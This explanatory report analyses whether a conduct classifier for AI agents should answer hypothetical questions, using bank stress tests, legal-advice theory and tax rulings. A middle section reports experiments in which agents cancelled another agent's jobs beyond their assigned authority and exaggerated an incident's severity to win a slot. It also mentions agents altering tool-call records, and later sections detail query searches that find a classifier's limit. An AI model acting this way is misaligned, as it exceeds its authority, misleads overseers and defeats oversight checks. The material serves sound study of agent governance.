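For years, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept secret the models it used to stress-test the country's largest banks. These tests estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and the results affect how much capital it must hold. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) examines whether regulators should show banks the models. It quotes Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, who warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test." Banks complained that under secrecy, even their best preparations could end in an unexpected and costly failure.

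In Leitner and Williams's model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate from its own model. A bank always passes if it buys the safe asset, but if it buys the risky one, it passes only when the regulator's estimate is high enough. If it fails, it has to give up the asset and bear a cost.

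If the regulator reveals its estimate first, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is good enough to pass, even if it knows the asset is bad. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to rely on what it knows about the danger. Suppose it would gain $2 million from passing with the risky asset and lose $6 million from failing. It will then buy the asset only if it thinks the chance of passing is at least 75%, and because good assets tend to get good estimates, it will buy mostly good ones. But secrecy can also deter the bank from buying assets that would have benefited society.

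A regulator can reduce that second problem by making the test easier. Leitner and Williams show that when the regulator can adjust the difficulty freely, complete secrecy is always better than complete disclosure. Partial disclosure can be better still, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk or capital shortfalls do little damage, according to the published version (Leitner and Williams, 2023). But if banks differ enough from one another and must all pass the same test, full disclosure is better than full secrecy. Businesses would often differ that much in a trade with one gift limit for small workshops and large manufacturers.

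The Federal Reserve has meanwhile moved toward openness. Before it published full models, it released some equations and showed how its models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams warned that such examples could lead banks to hold more similar assets. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on the models and on the hypothetical recessions used in the stress test. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reported that Stephen Miran, a Fed governor, supported the plan because the test had not yet faced the scrutiny that disclosure and public comment would bring.

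The board adopted the changes on September 30, 2026, by a vote of six to one, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The final rules largely follow the 2025 proposals, TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reported. The board will invite comments every year on the scenarios and any material changes to the models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's two most recent results. Governor Michael Barr dissented, saying the changes would significantly weaken the test and could leave it without credibility. The rules are too new to show whether banks will exploit the published models.

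The argument for keeping bank stress-test models secret doesn't transfer easily to a conduct classifier. In Leitner and Williams's model, secrecy works because the bank must commit itself before it learns the result, and it loses something if it fails. An agent that asks about a planned present learns the verdict before sending anything, and if the verdict is unfavorable, it loses only the time it takes to choose another present. In the model's terms, every answer reveals the classifier's estimate. If this kind of gaming were the main danger, the classifier would have to refuse queries about real presents as well as hypothetical ones.

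### Agents that knew their limits

A recent experiment suggests that knowing a limit may influence AI agents less than what they stand to gain by crossing it. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, put pairs of agents in a simulated system for testing and releasing software. Each agent had to finish its own release by a deadline, and both depended on the same pool of machines. Their accounts let them cancel or restart each other's jobs, but a written assignment told each agent that it was responsible only for its own release, so it knew exactly where its authority ended.

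Kanchi varied three things. The agent's reward depended either on its own result or on beating the other agent. The list of possible actions either included or omitted interfering with the other agent's release, though the tools for it were always available. The instructions either stated the effect of interfering or left it out. Three models went through 52 runs in each combination, and a program checked the logs for *crossings*, actions that changed something belonging to the other agent.

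| Reward | Interference | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed, effect not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other agent | Listed, effect not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other agent | Listed, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The figures are runs with at least one crossing, out of 52. No agent interfered unless the option was on its list. When it was listed, competition raised the number of crossings, though only Sonnet's increase was large enough to rule out chance, and stating the effect raised the number for all three models. Some of GLM-5's zeros are less informative because it often returned no text when interference was not listed. In 347 of 396 crossings in this setting, the agent's reasoning mentioned the reward formula or its standing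 against the other agent, and in about half it wrote out the arithmetic. Those agents faced no penalty, but they otherwise resemble the supplier that weighs $2 of profit against the expected penalty.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never crossed the line in a combined 100 runs. Some of those runs took place in a second setting, a queue of security incidents, where Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed it in nine runs out of ten when the instructions listed the option and stated its effect. The newer models noticed the tempting option and usually turned it down because it would be harmful or unfair. Only about 28% of their stated reasons mentioned whose resource it was. Opus 5.5 may also have suspected it was being tested. Although the line was perfectly clear, these refusals look more like the moral deliberation Shiffrin hoped for than like obedience to a line.

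Kanchi didn't compare agents that knew their limits with agents that didn't, so the experiment can't measure the effect of secrecy. It does show that models with the same written limit can behave very differently, and that small changes in presentation can raise one model's crossings from 0 to 52 out of 52. For agents like the older models, an operator might prevent more harm by leaving out tempting options and their payoffs than by hiding the limit.

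### When the limit is a poor stand-in for the harm

A price limit on presents is a *proxy rule*, a rule about something easy to observe that stands in for the harm it is meant to prevent. The harm here is that a purchasing manager chooses a supplier because of a present rather than the furniture. Price is usually related to that harm, but a $30 present can be a bribe and a $200 one can be innocent.

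If the classifier permitted all harmless presents and no harmful ones, telling agents the exact limit would do no damage. Agents that moved up to the limit would still be sending harmless presents, and agents that had been exceeding it would have a reason to stop. The argument for secrecy rests on the harmful acts that the classifier permits. The damage from revealing the limit depends on how many of these acts there are and how much agents gain from them.

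Suppose a classifier permits 60 of 100 presents, and three of the 60 would improperly influence the manager. Suppliers that choose among the permitted presents for ordinary reasons, such as the manager's taste in wine, will send a harmful one about 5% of the time. But the harmful presents are likely to be the most profitable because they influence the manager. A supplier that knows which presents the classifier permits, and cares only about winning the contract, will send one of those three every time. Measuring the classifier's error rate on ordinary presents would not reveal this.

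Kanchi found such a gap in the incident queue. Two agents each had an incident to resolve and needed the same emergency slot, which went to the more severe incident. With no safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. Kanchi then tried two safeguards separately: a fixed check that blocked any action on the other agent's incident, and a smaller model that judged each action before it ran, much as a conduct classifier would. Each stopped all the interference. The other agent missed its deadline in no runs with the fixed check and in one run with the model.

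The remaining deadline was missed because the agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident and took the slot, which both safeguards permitted. In a separate demonstration, the judging model blocked an action that would have helped the other agent, because the action named that agent's incident. The model's limit depended on whose incident an action named. This usually identified harmful actions correctly, but it sometimes permitted harm and sometimes blocked help.

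When the proxy is close to the harm, Holmes's view fits a conduct classifier well, and secrecy mainly keeps cautious agents from doing harmless things. The proxy is probably close for a classifier that checks whether a court order is valid, since there is little to gain from an order that is only just valid. When the proxy is far from the harm, knowing the exact limit can be dangerous, but knowing what the classifier doesn't check can be more dangerous. A supplier that learns the limit is exactly $75 can add at most $75 to the value of its present without breaking the rule, while one that learns the classifier doesn't check the date can send a $75 present on the morning the manager awards the contract.

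## What is lost when hypotheticals go unanswered

If a classifier refuses to rule on the $200 retirement watch, the agent writing the gift guidelines has to guess. People use answers to hypothetical questions to plan, stay within the rules, predict how others will react, and find mistakes in the rules. Refusal hinders some of these uses much more than others.

### Comparing options before choosing one

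An agent choosing between actions needs some idea of how each would be judged. The proposal for Model Specification Institutions relies on agents that can predict how a community would classify acts they are only considering, such as raising prices during a shortage, and that know which institution to ask when they can't tell.

Suppose the furniture supplier is deciding whether to store extra desks in case timber runs short next winter. Storage would cost $10,000, and there is a 20% chance of a shortage. If the supplier could raise its prices in a shortage, the extra desks would bring in $80,000, an expected gain of $16,000 before storage costs, so it should store them. If it had to keep its normal prices, they would bring in $30,000, an expected gain of $6,000, so it should not store them.

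The supplier has to decide about the warehouse now, and its decision depends on the verdict about a price rise that will probably never happen. It has no good-faith plan to raise prices by the health regulators' definition, because even with a favorable answer it would raise them only if the shortage came. Under an actual-transaction rule, its question would therefore go unanswered until winter, when the answer would be too late to help.

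The agent could also learn the rule by raising prices and seeing who objects. One way to measure how well an agent handles a community's rules is to compare its results with those of an agent that already knows them. If an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished, even the best learner falls short by at least the amount of that punishment. An answer to a hypothetical question lets the agent avoid the punishment and spares whoever the violation would have harmed.

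Much of the criticism CMS received in 2019 was also about planning. According to the Federal Register, commenters who wanted answers to hypotheticals said they would reduce the administrative burden of compliance, especially for small and rural providers. Another complaint was the cost of drafting an arrangement before asking about it. Commenters did not link this cost to small providers, but a fixed cost is a larger share of a small deal. A $5,000 legal bill is 10% of a $50,000 lease and 0.1% of a $5 million contract. CMS still refused to answer hypotheticals, but it agreed that a well-functioning opinion process could encourage new ways of organizing and paying for care.

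The complaint about drafting is weaker for AI agents, which can write a contract in minutes, but they still need facts that only other people can supply. To describe a training day for a customer's staff, the supplier's agent might have to get a quote from a hotel, agree on a date with the customer and find a speaker. If the classifier then forbids the event, all those people have wasted their time. A verdict on a rough outline would avoid this, although it would be less reliable than a verdict on the finished plan, and the agent would have to ask again before going ahead.

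### Advice that changes what people do

Legal advice can improve behavior only if people get it before they act. Kaplow and Shavell (1990), in *Legal Advice About Acts Already Committed*, modeled people who see a lawyer only afterward, when the lawyer can still help them decide which evidence to show a court. In one example, a client can reveal either of two facts and isn't sure which the court will treat more leniently. A lawyer's advice lowers the expected sanction from 2.6 to 2.1. People who expect such help are more willing to do things that might be punishable.

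The agencies' rules don't fit this finding well. The agencies accept questions about firm plans and about existing arrangements, where advice comes too late to prevent the first violation. But they refuse questions from people who are still deciding what to do, who could change course most easily.

The main argument that advice before an act is good for society comes from Shavell's *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts* (1988). A definite answer about whether an act is punishable can lead someone to do a lawful thing they had wrongly thought was forbidden, or to give up an unlawful thing they had wrongly thought was allowed. If the law forbids only harmful acts, both changes are improvements.

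Suppose the furniture supplier thinks there is a 50% chance that a present is forbidden. Sending a forbidden present does $1,000 of harm and brings a $1,000 penalty, while sending a permitted one does no harm.

| Supplier's gain from the present | Without a verdict | With a verdict | Value of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | Doesn't send it, because the expected penalty is $500 | Sends it only if permitted, for an average gain of $200 | $200 |
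| $600 | Sends it, for an average of $100 after the penalty | Sends it only if permitted, for an average gain of $300 | $200 |

In the first row, the verdict lets the supplier give a harmless gift it would otherwise have withheld, and in the second it stops a harmful gift. Because the penalty equals the harm, the verdict is worth as much to society as to the supplier.

That equality no longer holds if the penalty is too low. Suppose the supplier expects a forbidden present to cost it $1,000, then learns that other firms' reactions would cost it only $300. It will now send the present for a gain of $400, even if it knows the present is forbidden, and do $1,000 of harm. Shavell was therefore more guarded about advice on the size and likelihood of penalties, concluding that it is sure to help only when expected penalties match the harm. A classifier that returns only "permitted" or "forbidden"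 gives no advice about penalties.

Advice can also be worth more to the asker than to everyone else. In *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, Kaplow and Shavell (1992) concluded that people seek the right amount of advice under strict liability, where they pay for any harm they cause. They seek too much under a negligence rule, where they pay only if they took less care than the law required.

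A gift limit works more like the negligence rule, because a supplier just above the limit faces a large penalty and one below it faces none. A supplier about to send a $76 hamper would pay almost $3,000 to learn that the limit is $75, if the penalty would cost it that much. Society gains almost nothing, because a $76 hamper does barely more harm than a $75 one. Boundary-probing queries tend to be like this, with answers worth much more to the asker than to society. When each answer takes hours of a lawyer's time, the excess questions are a real waste, but a classifier's verdict takes so little to produce that many pointless queries would do little damage.

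The same article found that when advice points out mistakes the legal system is likely to make, people want too much of it under both rules. For a classifier, that would mean agents looking for wordings that get a forbidden present approved. The forbidden presents would be a much bigger problem than the wasted computing time.

### Rules that are always slightly wrong

Shavell's argument assumes that the law forbids the right acts, but Bundy and Elhauge (1993), in *Knowledge About Legal Sanctions*, objected that it never does so perfectly. They imagined courts that can tell careful drivers from negligent ones with 80% accuracy. If the penalty is $5,000, a negligent driver can expect to pay $4,000 for an accident and a careful one $1,000. If deterring negligence takes an expected penalty of $5,000, the legislature can raise the actual penalty to $6,250, but careful drivers can then expect to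 pay $1,250. Lawmakers have to trade one error against the other, so even the best available rules permit some harmful acts and punish some harmless ones. Accurate advice about the law will therefore sometimes teach people to use a loophole or scare them away from something useful.

Bundy and Elhauge nevertheless concluded that advice does more good than harm, if lawmakers have made that trade-off as well as they can. People who overestimate or underestimate the penalty behave as though it were set above or below the best level. Both mistakes make things worse on average, and advice corrects them. Without advice, people's beliefs about the penalty also vary more, which makes it harder to set one that suits everyone.

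They allowed two exceptions. The effect of advice is uncertain if lawmakers set the penalties badly, and ignorance can be useful when the people who would behave worst are the most likely to overestimate the danger. The second exception is a version of the case for secrecy, and it requires evidence about who is mistaken and in which direction. An operator that refused hypotheticals to keep agents cautious would need to show that it was deterring its reckless agents rather than its careful ones.

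Bundy and Elhauge also considered whether lawyers should judge each request separately. The legal scholar William Simon had argued that a lawyer should withhold even accurate advice when giving it would not "promote justice." Bundy and Elhauge replied that lawyers would often misjudge which advice was harmful, and that fear of being wrong would make them withhold useful advice too. They expected poor and unsophisticated clients, and those with small or one-off claims, to lose the most. A classifier that refused any query it flagged as suspicious would have the same problem. A large supplier could employ someone to learn which phrasings the classifier would answer, while a workshop that sends one hamper a year would be refused.

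Some knowledge of how a rule is applied helps honest people in particular. Bundy and Elhauge argued that a taxpayer with a valid deduction can learn to record it so that it isn't rejected by mistake. They were answering Shavell, who had concluded that advice on lowering one's chance of a penalty only encourages harmful acts. Similarly, an agent planning a real retirement present for a manager could ask about imaginary ones and learn that the classifier forbids a $200 watch unless the agent states that the manager has no more contracts to award.

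### Why taxpayers seldom ask

Few taxpayers in the United States seek advance rulings, even though they can, which casts some doubt on how useful advance answers are. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, counted 1,436 private letter rulings in 2007, down from 5,782 in 1981. In 2007 taxpayers also filed 79,479 appeals within the IRS and 30,869 tax cases in court. The gap is very large, though the comparison is rough because many of those appeals must have concerned ordinary deductions that nobody would seek a ruling on.

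Cost only partly explains why taxpayers rarely request IRS rulings. A ruling cost up to $10,000 in 2007, but rulings were also fairly uncommon before 1987, when they were free. Givati's main explanation is that asking attracts attention. The IRS audited only about 1% of returns, but it is certain to examine a transaction that a taxpayer asks about. Suppose an unfavorable reading of the law would add $100,000 to a company's tax, and there is a 50% chance that the IRS would adopt it. The company's expected loss is $500 (1% of $50,000) if it says nothing, and the full $50,000 if it asks and goes ahead with the deal. Givati thinks penalties change this very little, because a taxpayer who adopts a defensible reading of an unclear law is unlikely to incur one.

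The IRS audited nearly all of the largest companies in some industries, but even they had reasons not to request rulings. An auditor may overlook a doubtful item that a ruling request would point out. Rulings also come from the IRS's national office, whose staff are more expert than local auditors and make fewer mistakes. Taxpayers benefit from mistakes because they can keep the favorable ones and appeal the others. The IRS publishes its rulings with names removed, so it may hesitate to give one taxpayer a favorable reading that thousands of others will then cite. If a taxpayer withdraws a request because the answer looks unfavorable, the national office tells the officials responsible for that taxpayer's return.

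According to The Tax Adviser, many businesses seeking state rulings, too, don't want to supply facts that could identify them even if the ruling is published without names. A few states accept anonymous requests, but a company that sends the same request to several states may still be recognized.

Taxpayers are reluctant to ask partly because of the actual-transaction rule. They must certify that their plan is real, so a question about a doubtful plan becomes evidence against them. If hypothetical questions were allowed, a query would reveal much less about the asker. That would encourage honest people with doubtful plans to ask before acting, but it would protect dishonest people in the same way.

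How openly agents query a conduct classifier depends largely on who sees the queries. They have little reason to hold back unless the operator passes queries to other firms in the trade, in which case they will ask about gifts of chocolates but not watches. Not asking also protects a supplier less than it protects a taxpayer, because any firm that hears about the watch can describe it to the classifier and get a verdict.

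### Predicting verdicts on other people's acts

Firms that punish others for giving forbidden gifts also need verdicts, because in Hadfield and Weingast's theory each firm punishes only if it expects the rest to do the same. But they can usually wait until a gift has actually been given. A customer that learns a supplier has sent a competitor's manager an $80 hamper, for example, can ask about that hamper.

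Even so, the customer's question would fail the agencies' tests, because the customer is not a party to the gift and has no plan to give one. The Federal Election Commission, for example, excludes questions about third parties. A classifier that copied this part of the actual-transaction rule would refuse such questions from the firms whose reactions are supposed to give its verdicts force.

Only some of these firms' questions are truly hypothetical. A customer drafting a two-year supply contract might want a clause that lets it leave if the supplier gives a forbidden gift. To judge whether the clause is too harsh, the customer has to know what sort of gift would trigger it. A firm may also want to know whether it would be acceptable to drop a supplier as soon as someone on social media accuses it of not paying its taxes, or only after a court has ruled. A firm that settles this in advance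 can treat all its suppliers alike.

Agents can also use imaginary cases to notice when a rule has changed. An agent that submits the same ten invented gifts on the first of each month will see a change in the verdicts before it sends a real one. Otherwise, it might not learn of the change until customers stopped buying. A public notice of every change would work as well, but the operator might not know that an update to the model behind the classifier had changed its verdicts.

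On the whole, coordination is a weaker reason to answer hypotheticals than planning is. It mostly requires that anyone be allowed to ask about an act, no matter who committed it.

### Finding mistakes in the rules

An auditor can hardly check a classifier for errors without invented cases. To find out whether it treats small workshops more harshly than large manufacturers, the auditor would submit the same $60 present twice and change only the sender. Real presents almost never come in such pairs. Using only real presents would also leave rare situations nearly untested. If one present in 1,000 arrives in the week before a contract award, the auditor would have to collect about 100,000 real presents to see 100 of that kind, but could invent 100 in a few minutes.

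Rule-makers also need invented cases to find harmful acts that a rule permits. In 2022 the tax law professor Andrew Blair-Stanek and the computer scientists Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed Shelter Check, a system that would search tax law for ways of avoiding tax that lawmakers never intended. Legislators could run a draft bill through it and close the gaps before voting. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), the same three tested whether language models could check known tax strategies, fill in missing steps and devise complete strategies. A model produced one strategy that was new.

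A tax adviser could use the same tool to find gaps and sell them. Who benefits depends largely on who searches first and how quickly the rule-maker can respond. A trade body that learns its classifier ignores the date of a gift can correct the policy that afternoon, while a legislature may take years. Finding gaps also doesn't require answering everyone, since the operator could accept invented cases from auditors and refuse them from suppliers. But the operator would then miss the mistakes that thousands of users find by accident, and a supplier puzzled by a verdict could not vary the description to see what caused it.

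Muslim jurists in the eighth century argued about invented cases. Malik ibn Anas, the leading jurist of Medina, reportedly declined to answer questions about things that had not happened. When Asad ibn al-Furat, a student from North Africa, kept asking what the ruling would be if the facts were slightly different, Malik is said to have told him to go to Iraq, where the followers of Abu Hanifa, who became the Hanafi school, worked through long series of imaginary cases.

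Some jurists declined to rule on hypothetical cases because a ruling was a claim about what God required, and they thought it wrong to risk a mistake when nobody needed the answer. The Hanafi reason for answering them appears in a story about Abu Hanifa, who asked an older scholar about a missing husband who comes home to find that his wife has remarried. The scholar asked whether this had really happened and, when told it hadn't, refused to discuss it. Abu Hanifa replied that scholars prepare for trouble before it comes, so that they know the way into it and the way out.

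Asad did go to Iraq. According to the traditional account, he later took the Iraqis' questions to Egypt and put them to Ibn al-Qasim, one of Malik's best-known students, who answered as he believed Malik would have. A revised collection of those answers, the *Mudawwana*, became one of the main law books of Malik's school. Malik's refusal did not stop people from asking the questions. If a classifier turns an agent away, the agent can likewise ask another language model to predict the verdict, and it will then plan around a guess that no other firm has agreed to rely on.

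### Knowing the verdict and acting on it

All four uses are worth less if agents don't act on what they learn. An agent that predicts verdicts well can use that skill to choose violations nobody will notice. To catch this, an evaluator would have to count every forbidden act the agent commits, including the unpunished ones.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an analysis of a July test in which a model attacked a real software project. When the institute asked the model about this separately, it often said attacking would be harmful. But in replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

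Either verdict would have given that model little information it couldn't already produce. Shavell's supplier gives up a forbidden gift because it expects a penalty. Advice won't deter an agent that doesn't weigh the penalty or doesn't connect the question it answered with its current task. An auditor could put 10,000 invented cases to a classifier, find every verdict correct, and still not know what the agents that consult it will do. Other firms can still use the verdict to decide whether to stop dealing with the agent's owner, but only after the gift has been sent.

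## Rules between answering everything and refusing

A classifier's operator can ask for evidence of a plan, charge for answers, ration them, make them less precise, limit the protection they give, or publish them. These rules differ in how many queries they add to the search for the classifier's limit, how much they burden an honest planner, and how easily an agent can get around them. Without any such rule, an agent can find which of 1,024 possible gift limits applies in ten queries. Honest planners include the agent that is drafting gift guidelines and has no gift to send, and a supplier whose real gift happens to fall close to the limit.

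### Signed intent when nobody can go to prison

A plan and a probe can be worded identically, so a rule based on the text alone has to treat them the same way. If one in 100 queries with a given wording is a probe, refusing them all turns away 99 planners for every probe it stops. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the query.

Human agencies get some of that evidence from a signed certification. This deters lying because a named executive has to sign and lying to a federal agency is a crime. But an AI agent can't go to prison, and a trade body's classifier is not a federal agency. Even if the law applied, it would cover only statements the speaker knew were false, and an owner whose agent sends 300 queries overnight may not know about any of them.

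One substitute is to make the owner pay for a false certification, even if the owner did not know about it. The operator would first have to find the owner. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues for a public register that would tie each agent to a person or business that others can sue. If the law also required anyone dealing with an agent to check its registration, revoking the registration would quickly make the agent worthless to its owner, which could be a much bigger threat to a supplier than a fine.

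Another substitute is a deposit. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a company that provides an agent deposits money to back specific promises, such as never paying a merchant outside an approved list. Software records each action the agent takes through its tools and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, so any later change to the record can be detected. A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a claim, and an independent verifier checks the record. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives a fixed sum; otherwise, the provider keeps the bond. The system doesn't rely on the agent's own account, which may be false. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of a security breach in which agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

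A gift classifier could adapt this by holding a $50 deposit for each query and keeping it only if the agent gets a favorable verdict and doesn't send the gift within a month. An agent willing to lose $100 could leave two favorable verdicts unused, which is enough to find the limit in at most 45 queries. If it were willing to lose $250, it could leave five unused and would need at most 11 queries. An agent that started with the most expensive gift card and worked down would lose nothing, because it would send the first card the classifier permitted.

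The deposit would also cost honest suppliers money. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, Hua and colleagues detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% once the agents recorded approvals and actions in a structured form. With structured records, the false-positive rate was 7.4%. At that rate, a supplier that sent every promised gift would still lose an average of $3.70 per favorable verdict. The system also handles only promises that a program can check. A program can detect that no hamper went out, but it can't easily determine whether the supplier had a good excuse. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) find a similar trade-off in a model of agent markets, where a larger stake can discourage misconduct but also make honest work more expensive.

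An operator could stop pretending that agents are making a promise and let them forfeit the $50 openly. The agent drafting gift guidelines could then ask about its $200 watch without lying, and the deposit would become a fee for asking a hypothetical question.

The operator could also check queries against later acts, as the IRS does. Under the IRS procedure for 2026, a taxpayer who receives a ruling on a completed deal must attach a copy to the tax return. If a taxpayer withdraws a request after the IRS has formed an unfavorable opinion, the IRS generally tells its examiners, unless the taxpayer states in writing that it is abandoning the deal. The operator could require the same statement after an unfavorable verdict from the classifier. This would help catch suppliers that send forbidden gifts anyway, but not those that only wanted information, since they could truthfully state that they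 would not send the gift.

### Evidence tied to one act

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a way to get evidence from someone other than the agent. The agent declares the act it wants to carry out, and a central hub issues a random identifier for it. The agent then collects signed statements from independent sources. Each statement confirms one fact and carries the identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule to the facts and records the decision. If the rule permits the act, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. In one example, an agent that wants to prescribe a controlled drug needs statements about the patient's records, drug interactions and the prescriber's license.

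For a gift, the supplier's accounts department could confirm that it had set aside $512, and the customer could confirm that it had no contract award pending. The agent couldn't reuse either statement for a $256 hamper. A ten-query search would need ten sets of signatures, and someone in accounts might question why the price kept changing. If the hub also placed the order whenever the verdict was favorable, nobody could get a favorable verdict on a gift without buying it.

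The signatures prove facts about the act, but not the reason for it. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent can request a properly documented act for the wrong purpose, or divide a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate. The supplier working down through the gift cards would pass every check. Gathering statements also takes time, which may be worthwhile for a prescription but probably isn't for a box of chocolates. The agent drafting guidelines would get no answer, because nobody can confirm facts about a manager who doesn't exist.

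### Fees

Human agencies charge too much for a ten-query search to make sense. The table uses assumed figures of ten hours of CMS work per opinion and one cent per classifier verdict.

| Who answers | One answer | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| IRS, standard letter ruling, 2026 | $43,700 | $437,000 |
| IRS, taxpayer with gross income under $400,000, 2026 | $3,450 | $34,500 |
| CMS, at the $220 an hour it adopted in 2019 | $2,200 | $22,000 |
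| HHS Office of Inspector General, 1998 | $1,500 to $3,000 | $15,000 to $30,000 |
| Conduct classifier | $0.01 | $0.10 |

The agencies set these fees largely to recover their costs. An operator that wanted to discourage probing would have to charge far more than a verdict costs to produce. At $20 a query, the ten queries needed to find the limit would cost $200. If knowing the limit were worth $5 per gift, a supplier would recover that cost after 40 gifts, and one sending 1,000 gifts would pay 20 cents per gift for the search. A workshop that sends one $40 box of chocolates a year and asks about it once would pay half the gift's value. The fee therefore mostly deters small suppliers, although large ones gain the most from probing.

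An agent that pays a fee for each query is also likely to find the limit to within a few dollars, because it keeps searching until the next query costs more than the answer is worth, and the last answers are worth the least.

The operator could charge more for each successive query. If the first cost $1 and the price doubled each time, ten queries would cost $1,023. A supplier that asked about possible gifts in order of preference, and found that the third was permitted, would pay only $7. But ten suppliers that each asked one question and shared the answers would pay $10 in total.

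The IRS bases eligibility for its reduced fees on income, and it adds together the incomes of corporations under common control so that a large company can't use a small subsidiary to pay less. A classifier's operator could likewise count queries by owner, so that copies of one supplier's agent would share a single count. Independent suppliers could still pool their answers.

Lower fees for small businesses would reduce the burden on the workshop. In the Federal Register, CMS said it would consider discounts for small and rural practices but did not set any. In 1998 the HHS Office of Inspector General rejected a scale based on profits as impractical, and noted that the law had no exception for hardship.

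### Query caps and pooled answers

A cap of three queries a month would leave a supplier with 128 possible limits after the first month. If the limit didn't change, the supplier could still find it in the fourth month. Four suppliers working together could find it on the first day.

The cap would barely affect a supplier with one gift in mind, and a supplier with 300 candidates could rank them and ask about its favorites. It would hinder the agent drafting guidelines more, because the agent might need to ask about watches, dinners, samples and holiday baskets, each at several prices, which could take a year.

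A cap on queries works only if users can't easily get new identities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using its models' answers to improve their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. A cap of 100 exchanges per account would still have allowed 2.4 million, and finding the gift limit takes only ten.

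Gatta and colleagues point out that when identities are easy to create, one owner can run many agents at once and replace any that gets a bad reputation. Registration would make new identities harder to create. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law should eventually require AIs that act in public to act through registered entities. A voluntary register would fail when both sides of a deal preferred secrecy, and agents could present false credentials even if registration were mandatory.

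The operator could also monitor for searches spread across several accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) finds that when a provider can't tell which accounts belong together, it can spot a coordinated campaign only if the accounts look more unusual than any group of honest users who happen to behave alike. Monitoring can catch large campaigns whose queries resemble a dataset, but ten suppliers asking about ten hampers in December would look like ordinary business.

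It is also unclear what would be wrong with pooling. A conduct classifier is useful because different firms can ask about the same gift and get the same verdict. A rule against sharing verdicts would stop a supplier from showing a customer that its gift was permitted.

### Unclear answers near the limit

The operator might have the classifier refuse to answer when a gift is close to the limit. If the limit is $75 and the classifier refuses from $65 to $85, a halving search gets its first refusal on the sixth query, at $80. An agent that knows the classifier refuses within $10 of the limit then has 11 possible limits left, compared with 16 if it had received an ordinary verdict. It can find the lower edge of the refusal range in four more queries and add $10 to get the limit. That makes ten queries in total, the same as without refusals. An agent that doesn't know the width of the range can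 find both edges in 14 queries and take the midpoint.

The operator could put the limit at a random point within the silent range, so the agent would know only that the limit was somewhere between $65 and $85. But suppliers that act only on favorable verdicts would stop at $64, and the operator could get the same result by setting the limit at $64 and answering every query.

A supplier with a real gift near the limit would lose the most. If it wanted to give a $70 framed photograph of the customer's new office, it would have to give up a permitted gift or risk giving a forbidden one. Customers would lose too. If a supplier had already sent an $80 hamper, its customers couldn't learn whether the gift was forbidden, so they couldn't count on one another to stop buying from it. But if the classifier answered questions about past gifts, a supplier could pretend to be a customer and ask about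 an imaginary one.

Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, explains that refusing cases near the limit is the best defense when agents already know the classifier and alter their descriptions to get just past the limit. When agents don't know the classifier, this backfires because they can infer from each refusal that the limit is nearby. To learn a rule with error ε, an agent needs a number of queries roughly proportional to log(1/ε) if refusals cluster near the limit, and to 1/ε if the classifier refuses at a fixed rate everywhere.

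Random refusals give a single price limit little of that protection. If the classifier refused one query in five at random, the agent could ask again at a neighboring price, and its search would take about 12.5 queries on average. The classifier would refuse honest planners just as often, even when they asked about a $10 calendar.

Random verdicts near the limit would slow the search more. If the classifier gave the wrong verdict 30% of the time within $10 of the limit, each answer there would provide only 0.12 bits of information, and separating the last 21 possibilities would take about 37 queries. That figure assumes the noise is redrawn for each query, so repetition averages out the errors. *ADS-C* (2026), which describes ways to make a classifier's answers less useful for training a copy, instead fixes the noise for each input, but some inputs then always get the wrong verdict. For example,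 the classifier could always reject one supplier's $70 gift and always approve another's $78 gift.

With fresh noise, two firms could also get opposite verdicts on the same hamper, so neither could predict how the rest of the trade would react. A supplier that lost its customers because of a random verdict would have good reason to complain. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, notes that randomized rules may be necessary for the best possible accuracy when people adapt to a classifier, but that they can be legally problematic.

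### Verdicts that protect only one act

The operator can limit the effect of a favorable verdict instead of hiding information. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory opinions* provision on campaign finance, a Federal Election Commission opinion approving an activity may be relied on by people involved in that activity or in one "indistinguishable in all its material aspects." Anyone who relies on the opinion and follows it in good faith is safe from sanctions under the campaign finance laws. CMS adopted nearly the same wording in 2019. It also allowed itself 30 working days to decide whether an arrangement matches one it has already approved, half the time it allows for a new opinion.

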